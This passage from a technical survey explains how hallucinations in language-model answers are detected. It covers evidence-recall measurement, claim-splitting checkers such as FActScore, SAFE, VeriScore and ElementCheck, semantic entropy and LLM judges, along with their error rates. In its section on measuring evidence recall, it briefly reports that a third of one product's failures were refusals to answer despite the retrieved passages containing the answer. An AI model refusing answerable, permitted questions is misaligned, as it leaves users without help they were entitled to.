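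Nearly all the Wikipedia losses came from claims whose correct label is "not enough information". Missing evidence does not explain them, because on claims with evidence in Wikipedia the judge was right about as often as before, on 56 FEVER claims instead of 57 and on 45 FEVER 2.0 claims instead of 44. For 39 of the 65 "not enough information" claims, the small store had contained nothing on the subject, and the judge abstained. The full collection supplied related pages, and the judge usually declared the claim supported or refuted. It seems to have treated true passages about something else as evidence, although Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether those verdicts had some basis in the pages.

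It also means that u depends on what the retriever returns in place of the evidence. A judge may abstain when the retrieved text is irrelevant but give a verdict when it is closely related.

In the small stores, where retrieval is easy, 34 claims with a definite label still ended as "not enough information". The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those 33. In one case, it did not rule out that a film described as science fiction was also a horror film. In the other 18, the judge reached a verdict, but the system's validation rules replaced it with "not enough information". One rule called for an extra review of claims that report someone's words, and the word "states" triggered it in a claim about revenue going to Nigerian states.

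A better retriever could not have corrected any of these 33 errors. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) likewise found that answers are often unfaithful even when retrieval is good.

### Measuring evidence recall on one's own data

An operator can estimate r with a few hundred claims, adapting the method that Pavlíček and colleagues used:

1. Draw answers from real use and split them into claims, so that the sample contains the generator's own mistakes.
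2. Ask someone to establish whether each claim is true and to list the passages that settle it. Some claims need several passages together. To confirm that the founder of Acme was born in France, a reader might need one passage naming Mira as the founder, another giving Mira's birthplace as Alder and a third placing Alder in France. There may also be alternative sets.
3. Check whether the passages that the detector read include at least one complete set. The share of claims for which they do is r.
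4. Record how often the passages contain a false or outdated statement on the point. That share is m.
5. For each missing set, find out whether it was absent from the collection, not found by the search, or found and then dropped before the detector read it.
6. Calculate r, m and the detector's flag rates separately for true and false claims.

Step 5 shows whether the search or the collection needs repair. Of the 99 AVeriTeC claims with cited pages, only 39 had all of those pages in the full collection. The search found the complete set for nine claims, and six complete sets reached the judge. A better search method could have helped with at most 30 claims, while the 60 with missing pages needed a larger collection.

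With 200 claims and r around 0.7, the 95% margin of error is about six points either way. The margin is wider if many claims come from the same answers, because those claims share a context. The list of passages that settle each claim will also be incomplete, so r tends to come out too low. In Pavlíček and colleagues' full Wikipedia collection, keyword search retrieved complete evidence for 11 fewer FEVER claims than the combined method, but its accuracy was higher, at 66% versus 62%.

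Another method takes less work because it needs no reference answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels of sufficiency in 93% of 115 difficult cases. Judging sufficiency is more informative than scoring passages for relevance, which Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* calls the wrong thing to measure.

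However, Joren and colleagues deliberately count a context as sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong. The share of sufficient contexts is therefore closer to r + m, whereas the detector's value depends on r − m. When 90% of contexts are sufficient and s − f = 0.8, the gap is 0.64 if m is 0.05 (so r is 0.85), but 0.24 if m is 0.30 (so r is 0.60). An operator who uses an automatic sufficiency rating still has to check a sample of the passages for accuracy.

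Models can also answer correctly without sufficient context. The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested did so 35% to 62% of the time, and a strict detector would flag many of those correct answers.

Rerunning the detector with the passages that settle each claim inserted by hand also helps. If the detector then separates true claims from false ones well, the retriever needs improving; if it doesn't, better retrieval will achieve little. The answering model can be tested the same way. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) sorted a commercial product's failures like this and found that, in pilot runs, a third were refusals to answer even though the retrieved passages contained the answer.

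## Checking claims against evidence found by search

A checker can search for evidence about each claim in a finished answer, on the web or in a collection such as Wikipedia, rather than relying only on the passages that the answering model received. This is the usual way to look for open-domain hallucinations, and it works even when the model had no context.

### From an answer to a score

Suppose a model without any context answers: "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine, Ervebo, in March 2019. It comes from Merck and is a remarkable achievement." A typical checker works through six steps:

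1. It splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The first sentence contains two, one about the vaccine being the first and one about the date.
2. It rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it alone. "It comes from Merck" becomes "Ervebo comes from Merck", because a search engine can do nothing with "it".
3. It drops whatever nobody could check, such as the opinion that the vaccine is a remarkable achievement.
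4. It searches for evidence, often with the claim itself as the query.
5. A language model reads the results and decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or leave it open. This is natural language inference with the search results as the premise.
6. It combines the verdicts into a score, usually the share of claims that the evidence supports.

In the table, the search results are invented but the facts in them are real.

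| Claim | What the search returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ervebo was the first Ebola vaccine that the FDA approved | an FDA announcement that says so | supported |
| The FDA approved Ervebo in March 2019 | the same announcement, dated 19 December 2019 | contradicted |
| Ervebo comes from Merck | Merck's page about the vaccine | supported |

The evidence supports two of the three claims, so the score is 67%. A model could get 100% by making only one safe claim, so some checkers also measure recall. This is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. With K = 4, recall here is 50%, and the harmonic mean of the score and recall, called F1@K, is 57%.

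These scores are better for comparing models than for warning users. In this example, the user wanted to know when the FDA approved the vaccine, and the answer gets only the date wrong. An operator who wants to catch such errors should look at the verdict on each claim, since a single contradicted claim may be the one the user needs.

### The limit moves to the search

Step 5 is a context check that uses new passages, so the two-worlds argument still applies. In the earlier formula, r and m now describe the new search.

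Searching for evidence on a claim can be a large improvement over checking it against the original context. If the context gives only the year 2019, it is not enough to tell whether "December" or "March" is correct, but a search for the claim can find the exact day. The search may also cover pages that the first retriever never had. But using the claim as the query may favour pages that repeat its mistake. For example, "Twenty countries use the euro" shares more words with an outdated page than with a current one.

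A search often fails to settle whether a claim is true. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people judge 320 claims from model answers against Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the rest. Many checkers merge the last two groups into a single "unsupported" label. That label would cover 144 of these claims, but the results contradicted only nine of them, about 6%. The other 135 could be true or false, so here too an "unsupported" label does not show that a claim is false.

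### FActScore and SAFE

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave the method its standard form. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Freelancers split each biography into atomic facts, an average of 26 to 41 depending on the system, and checked each fact against English Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58% of those from ChatGPT and 71% of those from Perplexity AI, which had a search engine. Checking one biography by hand cost about $4.

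Min and colleagues counted a fact as correct if a source that users trust supported it, and did not try to measure truth in general. They examined 30 of Perplexity AI's facts that had been marked unsupported. Wikipedia was wrong in one case, and the annotators were wrong in three, typically because the person's own Wikipedia page omitted the fact.

An automated version of the check was much more accurate with retrieval. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's facts from memory, it gave a score of 82%. With Wikipedia passages to read, it gave 48%, much closer to the human score of 42.5%. With the best variant of the method for each system, the automated score came within two percentage points of the human one.

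An accurate total score doesn't show that a checker judges individual facts well, because opposite mistakes cancel out. A checker that accepts ten false facts and rejects ten true ones still gets the score exactly right. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller LLaMA model did, but its totals were sometimes further off because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts.

In 2024 Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, and LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics that require long answers. According to Bang and colleagues, SAFE ran on GPT-3.5 and searched Google, so its evidence could stay current. It added one step to resolve vague references and another to remove irrelevant claims, which made it slow. Song and colleagues report that processing 100 claims one after another took 35 minutes with GPT-4,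 and that the fixed instructions for the two added steps alone cost about $1.70.

Google may not have been essential for checking claims on LongFact's topics. *FactAlign* (2024) searched Wikipedia instead, and its claim counts per answer correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

SAFE agreed poorly with people in a later test. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, ran it with GPT-4o-mini on sentences with labels derived from human annotations. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on unsupported ones. SAFE scored between 53% and 59% on the five groups of answers, where guessing would score 50%. The scoring rule put SAFE at a disadvantage because SAFE produces many fragments, and a single undecided fragment could make a whole sentence count as unsupported.

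### Fewer claims and fewer calls

SAFE split one statement about a museum into "Longwood House is a place", "Longwood House is a Napoleonic Museum" and two versions of the claim that it is among the best. The trivial claims raise the score without adding useful information, and the overlapping ones count the same fact more than once.

VeriScore, the checker that Song and colleagues built, extracts only claims about an event or a state, together with the details of time and place that identify it. The model receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can work out what words like "it" or "there" refer to during extraction, without a separate rewriting step. Three raters compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments. VeriScore also extracted few claims from text with little to check, finding about three per hundred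 sentences in fiction, compared with about two per sentence in biographies.

Checking 400 answers with prompted commercial models still cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each, so the researchers trained smaller open models to do the same work. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that an average VeriScore check covers a 14-sentence answer and takes about 100 seconds. It uses 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to judge the claims. Their method, VeriFastScore, searches once for each sentence and puts all the results, about 4,000 tokens of evidence, into one prompt. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model then lists and judges every claim in a single call.

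VeriFastScore's scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 across individual answers and 0.94 across system averages. Agreement is lower on individual claims: VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gave another 18% a different verdict and missed 15%. Because it was trained on VeriScore's output, these figures measure how closely its results match VeriScore's, including any mistakes, rather than how often they are correct.

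*FIRE* (2024) has the model judge a claim from its own knowledge if it is confident and search only if it is not. This cut the cost of model calls by a factor of 7.6 and of searches by a factor of 16.5, and slightly improved accuracy. The risk is that a model that is confident but out of date will not search.

Usmanova and colleagues tested a similar design in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8. Their version always started with retrieved passages, and the model could request one more round. It did so for about a quarter of the AVeriTeC claims and just under a third of the ClimateCheck claims. Accuracy rose from 38% to 48% on AVeriTeC but fell from 60% to 56% on ClimateCheck, a difference of two claims. On both sets, the same model had done better with no evidence. The test therefore provides little evidence about FIRE's main idea, which is to skip the search when the model can already answer correctly.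 It does suggest that a second search cannot undo much of the harm if the first one returned misleading passages.

### When splitting changes the claim

Splitting can also produce claims that the answer never made. In an example from Song and colleagues, an answer says that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without testing whether the victory solidified the reputation.

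Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, list five properties of a good way to split a sentence into claims. Each claim should be checkable, follow from the original sentence, make sense alone and have a level of detail that suits the model judging it. Together, the claims should cover everything checkable in the sentence. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find the checkable part of a sentence, resolve its references and note relations such as cause or time order before writing the claims.

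They then compared ways of splitting. The methods in the first three rows of the table use the same 8-billion-parameter base model to split and the same model to judge. DyDecomp, a method that decides when to split, used a larger model to split and a different judge. The last column gives the average F1 over the supported and unsupported classes.

| Splitting method | Average number of pieces | F1 |
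|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained model | 8.1 | 71.8% |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9% |

Splitting a passage too finely makes checking less accurate, partly because each extra piece is another chance to wrongly reject a true passage. Suppose a checker accepts a passage only if it accepts every piece, and wrongly rejects 5% of true pieces, independently of each other. An entirely true passage then passes 66% of the time if it is split into eight pieces, and 31% if it is split into 23.

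Keeping more detail in each claim also causes a problem, because one wrong detail can make the entire claim count as unsupported. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example that, as of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. A short claim that France has 64.5 million people loses the date and the exclusion, so a source that includes the overseas departments would seem to contradict it. VeriScore keeps both details, but then a wrong year makes the whole claim unsupported, even if the population figure is right.

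TriQua stores the core of the claim as a triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and attaches the conditions to it as qualifiers. The judge checks the parts together but marks which one is wrong. If the year were wrong, two of the three parts would still count as supported. This method would score the Ebola answer at 75% instead of 67%, because "the FDA approved Ervebo" would be scored separately from the wrong date. The higher score is a fairer measure of how much of the answer is right, but it makes the error that matters to the user even less visible.

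Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores with human scores on 157 ChatGPT biographies from FActScore. The average difference was 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the model that ran the checker, compared with 8.7 to 9.0 for VeriScore. The gain was small, and the evidence came from Wikipedia articles rather than the open web. On short claims that came with their evidence, checking the claim whole worked better than any form of splitting. With the largest Qwen model, F1 was 86.2% without splitting, 85.9% for TriQua and 83.6% for VeriScore. Splitting seems most useful for long answers and can make results worse when there is only one claim to check.

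ElementCheck checks most sentences without splitting them. It lists the entities in a sentence and links each pair that the sentence connects through a checkable fact. If every entity can be reached from every other in at most three links, the model checks the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it checks each link separately. It then rewrites any parts it could not settle as new claims and searches again.

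The second search, which uses a better query, accounts for much of its success. When Wang and colleagues removed it and had GPT-4o-mini judge every sentence using the top ten Google results, the model recognised only 16% of unsupported sentences. Doubling the number of results reduced this to 11%, and supplying text from the full pages reduced it to 9%. Adding the second search to the original ten results raised it to 52%, but lowered the share of supported sentences that the model recognised from 95% to 89%.

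On 2,468 sentences that all the compared systems had judged, ElementCheck's balanced accuracy was 73.8%, about the same as VeriScore's 74.4%. ElementCheck was better at separating sentences the evidence contradicted from those the evidence left unsettled, with a three-way balanced accuracy of 57.1% compared with 51.8%. When the scoring also counted how many sentences each system managed to judge, ElementCheck had the best average result with each of five underlying models. Its balanced accuracy averaged only 65% to 70%, so even the best of these checkers gets many sentences wrong.

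### Rare facts, recent events and copied sources

Models make more mistakes about obscure subjects, and searches also find the least about them. In Min and colleagues' study, Wikipedia supported about 80% of ChatGPT's claims about the best-known people but only 16% of those about the most obscure. *WILDHALLUCINATIONS* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) collected 7,917 names of people, products, places and other things from real conversations with chatbots. Models made more errors about the 52% that had no Wikipedia page. The researchers had already removed names for which they found no usable web page, so the true gap is probably larger.

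More pages do not always provide more evidence. Zhao and colleagues noticed the same information repeated across several of the pages they collected. If nine sites copy a wrong date from a tenth, a checker finds ten sources that agree but provide only as much evidence as one. The answering model may have learned the date from the same sites, in which case the search can confirm the model's error even though it runs separately.

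Claims in news stories are even harder to check. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o and GLM, a Chinese model, write news stories from prompts containing deliberate errors, such as a wrong date for a tennis final. They extracted and checked 1,337 claims by hand. GPT-4o then judged the 697 claims from its own stories, first without search results and then with results from Google.

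| GPT-4o's verdict | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with sound reasoning or none | 49% | 69% |
| Correct, with wrong reasoning | 1% | 2% |
| Wrong | 5% | 13% |
| Undecided | 45% | 16% |

The researchers' summary that these systems can verify nearly 70% of claims refers to the 69% in this table, which covers GPT-4o's 697 claims, not all 1,337. Search helped mainly because GPT-4o reached a verdict more often, but the share of its verdicts that were correct fell from 91% to 84%. Irrelevant search results caused 55 of its 92 wrong verdicts, and in another ten cases the search returned nothing.

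Search raised the share of false claims that GPT-4o judged correctly from 38% to 70%, but it lowered the share for true claims from 87% to 67%. Part of the gain on false claims may come from GPT-4o rejecting claims that the search failed to confirm. For 114 claims the search returned nothing, yet GPT-4o still judged more than half of them correctly. Yao and colleagues suspect that it guessed "false" when it saw an empty list of results. That guess is usually right in a collection where 76% of the claims are false, but it would cause many false alarms in ordinary answers, where most claims are true.

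Finding nothing in a search is stronger evidence against some claims than others. One of the invented stories reports a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. No page denies that eruption, but a real one would be widely reported, so the lack of reports is strong evidence against it. Another claim places a free rave in a park in Watertown, Massachusetts, and a lack of reports is very weak evidence against that. When GPT-4o judged claims from memory, it was wrong, undecided or right for the wrong reason on 80% of those from local stories, compared with 39% of those from national and international ones.

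### Verifiers that ignore their evidence

Search only helps if the model uses the evidence it finds. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested this by having a model read a document, judge a claim and cite the sentences behind its verdict. They then deleted those sentences and repeated the question. A model that relies on its evidence should now answer "not enough information".

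The table gives results for FEVER, a large set of claims about Wikipedia articles. The last column shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept after the first deletion, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy with all the evidence | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% |
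| Llama 3.1 8B, REAL training | 96% | 1% |

The ordinary fine-tuned model had excellent accuracy, but its answers hardly changed when the evidence was removed. Its training examples always included the evidence, so it never had to learn when to abstain. The researchers' remedy, REAL, trains the model on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without it, and the correct answer without it is "not enough information". REAL was less accurate on unfamiliar material, scoring 75% on a set of climate claims where ordinary fine-tuning scored 84%.

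Some of the accuracy the models kept was legitimate, because a document often supports a claim in several places, and a model that cited one sentence could properly rely on another after the deletion. Deng and colleagues therefore repeated the deletion four times. At the end, GPT-4o-mini kept 22% of its original accuracy and Llama kept 32%.

A verdict from memory may well be true, and FIRE deliberately uses such verdicts to save money. But it is a problem when a checker presents such a verdict as the result of a search. Readers who see a citation will assume that the verdict is based on the cited page, but updating that page can't correct it.

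### Cost and delay

A context-only check needs no search, and even RT4CHART, which has several stages, costs only about one cent per answer with GPT-4o mini. Wang and colleagues compared four search-based checkers using the same model, and FastFact was the cheapest per answer. It relies on the model's own knowledge wherever it can.

| Checker | Model calls | Searches | Tokens read | Tokens written |
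|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 125 | 94 | 35,900 | 23,000 |
| VeriScore | 45 | 34 | 26,800 | 3,900 |
| ElementCheck | 26 | 21 | 21,600 | 3,800 |
| FastFact | 23 | 5 | 21,300 | 1,500 |

For FastFact, the third column counts requests to a service that fetches the text of web pages. FastFact's cost was low, but it reached a verdict on only 44% of sentences on average across the researchers' three benchmarks.

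VeriFastScore gives the best estimate of the delay that search adds, because its final step is a single context check on the collected evidence. Rajendhran and colleagues report that it is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore overall and 9.9 times as fast excluding search time. Since VeriScore takes about 100 seconds per answer, VeriFastScore takes about 15, with at most 10 spent running the model. The searches therefore add at least five seconds that a context-only check by the same model on a similar amount of text would avoid. Running the searches in parallel or doing fewer of them, as FIRE does, could shorten that wait, but a faster model would not.

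## Checking answers by repetition and by a second model

Some checks need neither a context nor a search. One is to ask the answering model the same question several times and compare the answers. Another is to ask the same model or a different one whether an answer is true. Both depend on what a model learned in training.

### Why invented details tend to vary

A language model usually picks each word at random, choosing more likely words more often. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to show how much the choice can vary. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability because its training text often mentions Messi. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so a model that writes "carpenter" once will probably write something else the next time.

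SelfCheckGPT tests for this variation. It draws 20 more answers to the same prompt, with the model's randomness setting turned up, and compares each sentence of the original answer with each of the extra answers. In the most accurate of the five versions that Manakul and colleagues tried, a language model takes one extra answer at a time as the context and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether it supports the sentence. A "no" counts as 1 and a "yes" as 0, and the sentence's score is the average. If 14 of the 20 extra answers do not support a sentence, it scores 0.7. This is a context check that uses the model's own answers in place of retrieved passages.

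Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people. Annotators found something inaccurate in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured average precision over all possible thresholds. Guessing would score 73% on this measure. The version with yes-or-no questions scored 93.4%, a version using an NLI model scored 92.5%, and the best measure based on GPT-3's own word probabilities scored 87.5%. The scores for whole passages had a correlation of 0.78 with human scores when the method used 20 extra answers, and this fell only to 0.76 with four.

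When the researchers replaced the 20 extra answers with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 0.86. The test may also overstate how well repetition works. Friel and Sanyal rejected this dataset for their own benchmark, partly because some of the accurate passages were Wikipedia pages that GPT-3 had memorised word for word. Memorised text hardly varies between answers, so those accurate sentences are unusually easy to recognise.

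### Semantic entropy

"Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" are three different strings with one meaning, so counting distinct strings would exaggerate how much a model's answers vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning first:

1. Ask the model the question ten times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. A language model or an NLI model decides this.
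3. Calculate p_i, the share of answers in group i.
4. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p_i ln p_i.

This is the simpler, "discrete" version. The standard version weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave them, and the two perform about equally well.

Suppose a model answers the Ebola question ten times without any context. Seven answers give December 2019, two give November 2019 and one gives December 2018. The entropy is

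H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

The lowest possible value is 0, when all ten answers agree, and the highest is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when no two do. The score of 0.80 applies to the question as a whole, so the seven correct answers get the same score as the three wrong ones. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer even if it gave the right date.

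The method can also group answers wrongly. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the question.

Across 30 combinations of datasets and small or medium-sized models from 2023, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy based on exact wording. For longer text, the researchers took biographies that GPT-4 had written, split them into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question.

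### Ten identical wrong answers

Now suppose a model whose training data end in 2025 is asked ten times how many countries use the euro, and answers "twenty" every time. All ten answers fall into one group with p = 1, so H = −1 × ln 1 = 0, the best possible score. But the answer has been false since January 2026. Semantic entropy therefore ranks this false answer as safer than the correct one about the Ebola vaccine.

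Agreement between answers measures how stable a model's output is, and a falsehood learned in training can be as stable as a fact. As in the two-worlds argument, the model would have given the same ten answers before Bulgaria joined, when they were true, so asking a hundred times would not reveal the error.

Ten identical answers do not even show that the output is fully stable. A model that gives a different answer 10% of the time will still produce ten identical ones in about 35% of cases, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. More samples would make this variation easier to detect.

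Farquhar and colleagues say that their method covers only errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and that it "does not guarantee factuality". Alansari and Luqman's survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), also lists confident errors as a weakness of uncertainty-based detectors.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how serious the weakness is. They asked four models trivia and science questions, drew 15 extra answers to each question, and separated the wrong answers that came out the same every time from those that varied. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two datasets.

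| Detector | Errors that vary | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy did poorly largely because the researchers selected errors that the model repeated every time. Identical answers have an entropy of zero, while some correct answers vary a little and score higher, so the AUROC can fall below 0.5. The second row is more informative because the selection did not force its result down. A model is also worse at recognising that an answer is false when it repeats that answer every time.

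Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied across repeated answers, but about as many identical errors, or slightly more. Repetition therefore misses a larger share of a bigger model's mistakes. The models tested were from 2024, and if the pattern has continued, semantic entropy will miss a larger share of current models' errors.

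### Errors that survive rephrasing

A checker can rephrase a question instead of repeating it word for word. Kim and colleagues used rephrasing to sort errors by whether the model can produce the right answer at all. They re-asked questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, using up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five randomness settings. They counted an error as recoverable if at least one attempt gave the correct answer, and as persistent if every attempt gave a wrong answer without expressing doubt. If no attempt was correct but at least one expressed doubt, they put the question in a separate class.

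They sorted the errors twice. The second time, they added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. They then gave existing detectors only the original question and checked how many errors of each type the detectors missed. The table shows the average for seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty.

| Type of error | Share, no invitation | Missed, no invitation | Share, with invitation | Missed, with invitation |
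|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 62% | 36% | 64% | 36% |
| Persistent | 36% | 34% | 4% | 50% |
| Never correct, some doubt | 2% | 23% | 32% | 31% |

Without the invitation to express doubt, the detectors missed persistent errors no more often than recoverable ones. A persistent error is wrong under every phrasing, but the wrong answer may differ each time, and a repetition check can detect that variation. Most of these questions moved to the last row once the model had permission to express doubt. The 4% that remained were errors the model asserted under every condition, and the detectors missed about 50% of those. That figure is rough because the standard deviation between detectors was 34 percentage points.

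The label "recoverable" is generous, because for the median question in that class, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama only 13%. Testing more paraphrases can reclassify a persistent error as recoverable but never the reverse, so the measured share of persistent errors is an upper limit. However, the labels changed little after about ten paraphrases.

The distinction between recoverable and persistent errors matters more for correcting errors than for detecting them. Without the invitation, the uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected but only 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that used outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors.

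Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that change from one attempt to the next, while Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist.

### Judges that use their own knowledge

A judge without a context reads a question and an answer and decides from its training whether the answer is true.

ChainPoll puts the same question to a judge several times:

1. GPT-3.5 reads the answer and a detailed prompt that asks whether it contains a hallucination. The prompt makes the judge write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.
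2. The judge does this five times.
3. The score is the share of "yes" verdicts, so three out of five gives 0.6.

One version of the prompt is used to check for open-domain hallucinations, and another to check whether the answer departs from the supplied documents. One sentence in the paper mistakenly labels both versions open-domain, but the tables are clear. In 2023 the average AUROC was 0.772 on open-domain data and 0.789 on closed-domain data. The table lists the four datasets separately and includes a version of ChainPoll with a simpler reasoning prompt.

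| Test data | Hallucinations | ChainPoll | Simpler prompt | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to a chatbot | open-domain | 0.697 | 0.629 | 0.555 |
| Trivia questions | open-domain | 0.847 | 0.818 | 0.784 |
| Covid-19 questions with retrieved passages | closed-domain | 0.785 | 0.707 | 0.686 |
| Questions needing arithmetic on a passage | closed-domain | 0.794 | 0.537 | 0.665 |

The detailed prompt made the most difference on the arithmetic questions, where the judge has to redo a calculation before it can assess the answer.

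The two averages are close, but that is weak evidence that ChainPoll detects both kinds of hallucination equally well, because the open-domain scores alone range from 0.697 to 0.847. GPT-4 supplied the labels for the trivia and Covid-19 questions, so on those sets the scores measure agreement with GPT-4. Friel and Sanyal tested two of SelfCheckGPT's weaker versions, but not the two that Manakul and colleagues found best.

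Repeating the judgement reduces only the judge's random mistakes. If a judge gives the wrong verdict 30% of the time, independently on each attempt, the majority of five verdicts is wrong only 16% of the time. But if the judge learned a falsehood in training, it may well give the same wrong verdict all five times. In ChainPoll's test, GPT-3.5 judged the answers and had also written most of them, so a falsehood it had learned could appear in an answer and then pass the check.

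Newer judges have much more knowledge to draw on, but when Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 no evidence, it misjudged about one in five of the real-world claims and nearly one in three of the climate claims.

### Training a judge to work without references

In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used search results to train a model to judge claims without search. Llama 3 8B wrote long answers to the LongFact prompts and split them into claims. The researchers labelled each claim with the help of Google results, then fine-tuned the same model to reply "True" or "False" when given only the claim.

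The RATE-FT method adds two things to this training. The model learns to follow each label with an explanation of why the evidence does or does not support the claim. It also trains on a question about each claim's main fact, paired with the correct answer. When the model is used as a judge, its first word gives the verdict, so the explanations require no extra computation.

| Method on LongFact claims | Balanced accuracy |
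|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 69.1% |
| Asking for "True" or "False" | 69.9% |
| Asking for reasoning first | 74.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.1% |
| RATE-FT without the extra questions | 77.5% |
| RATE-FT without the explanations | 77.9% |
| RATE-FT | 79.6% |

RATE-FT reached 83.8% with Llama 3.1 70B as the base model. Using a larger model and training both helped, but asking the small model to reason before answering gave most of the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning without training.

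A judge with a balanced accuracy of 80% can still be wrong about most of the claims it flags when most claims are true. In a pilot sample, 223 of 2,617 claims were false, or 8.5%. If the judge is right about 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, only about 27% of the claims it flags will be false.

Training also helped less on unfamiliar material. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 78.2% on biographies when it had trained on other biographies, but 74.7% when it had trained on LongFact. The untrained model scored 72.3%. Qin and colleagues did not report this test for RATE-FT. RATE-FT's labels also date from the time of the searches, so, like any other model, the judge will be out of date on facts that change later.

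For doubtful cases they propose a third verdict, "unknown", which passes the claim to an external tool. This raised the score to 85.0% when every "unknown" was counted as correct. Search-based checkers make many mistakes, so the combined system would do worse in practice.

### When a different model helps

If a model cannot recognise its own stable errors, a different model might. How much it helps depends on how often both are wrong about the same claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that each judged the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and ρ the correlation between those errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

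p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, the share rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with a better one that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%. In this example, making the second model more accurate helps more than making its errors less correlated with the first model's.

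Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. With simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When they used the models' written verdicts instead, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims on average. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. That figure should be lower for ordinary answers, because half of the test claims were false.

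The models in this study judged fixed claims. Errors may overlap more when one model judges another's answers, because the answering model has already selected claims that a language model tends to rate as likely.

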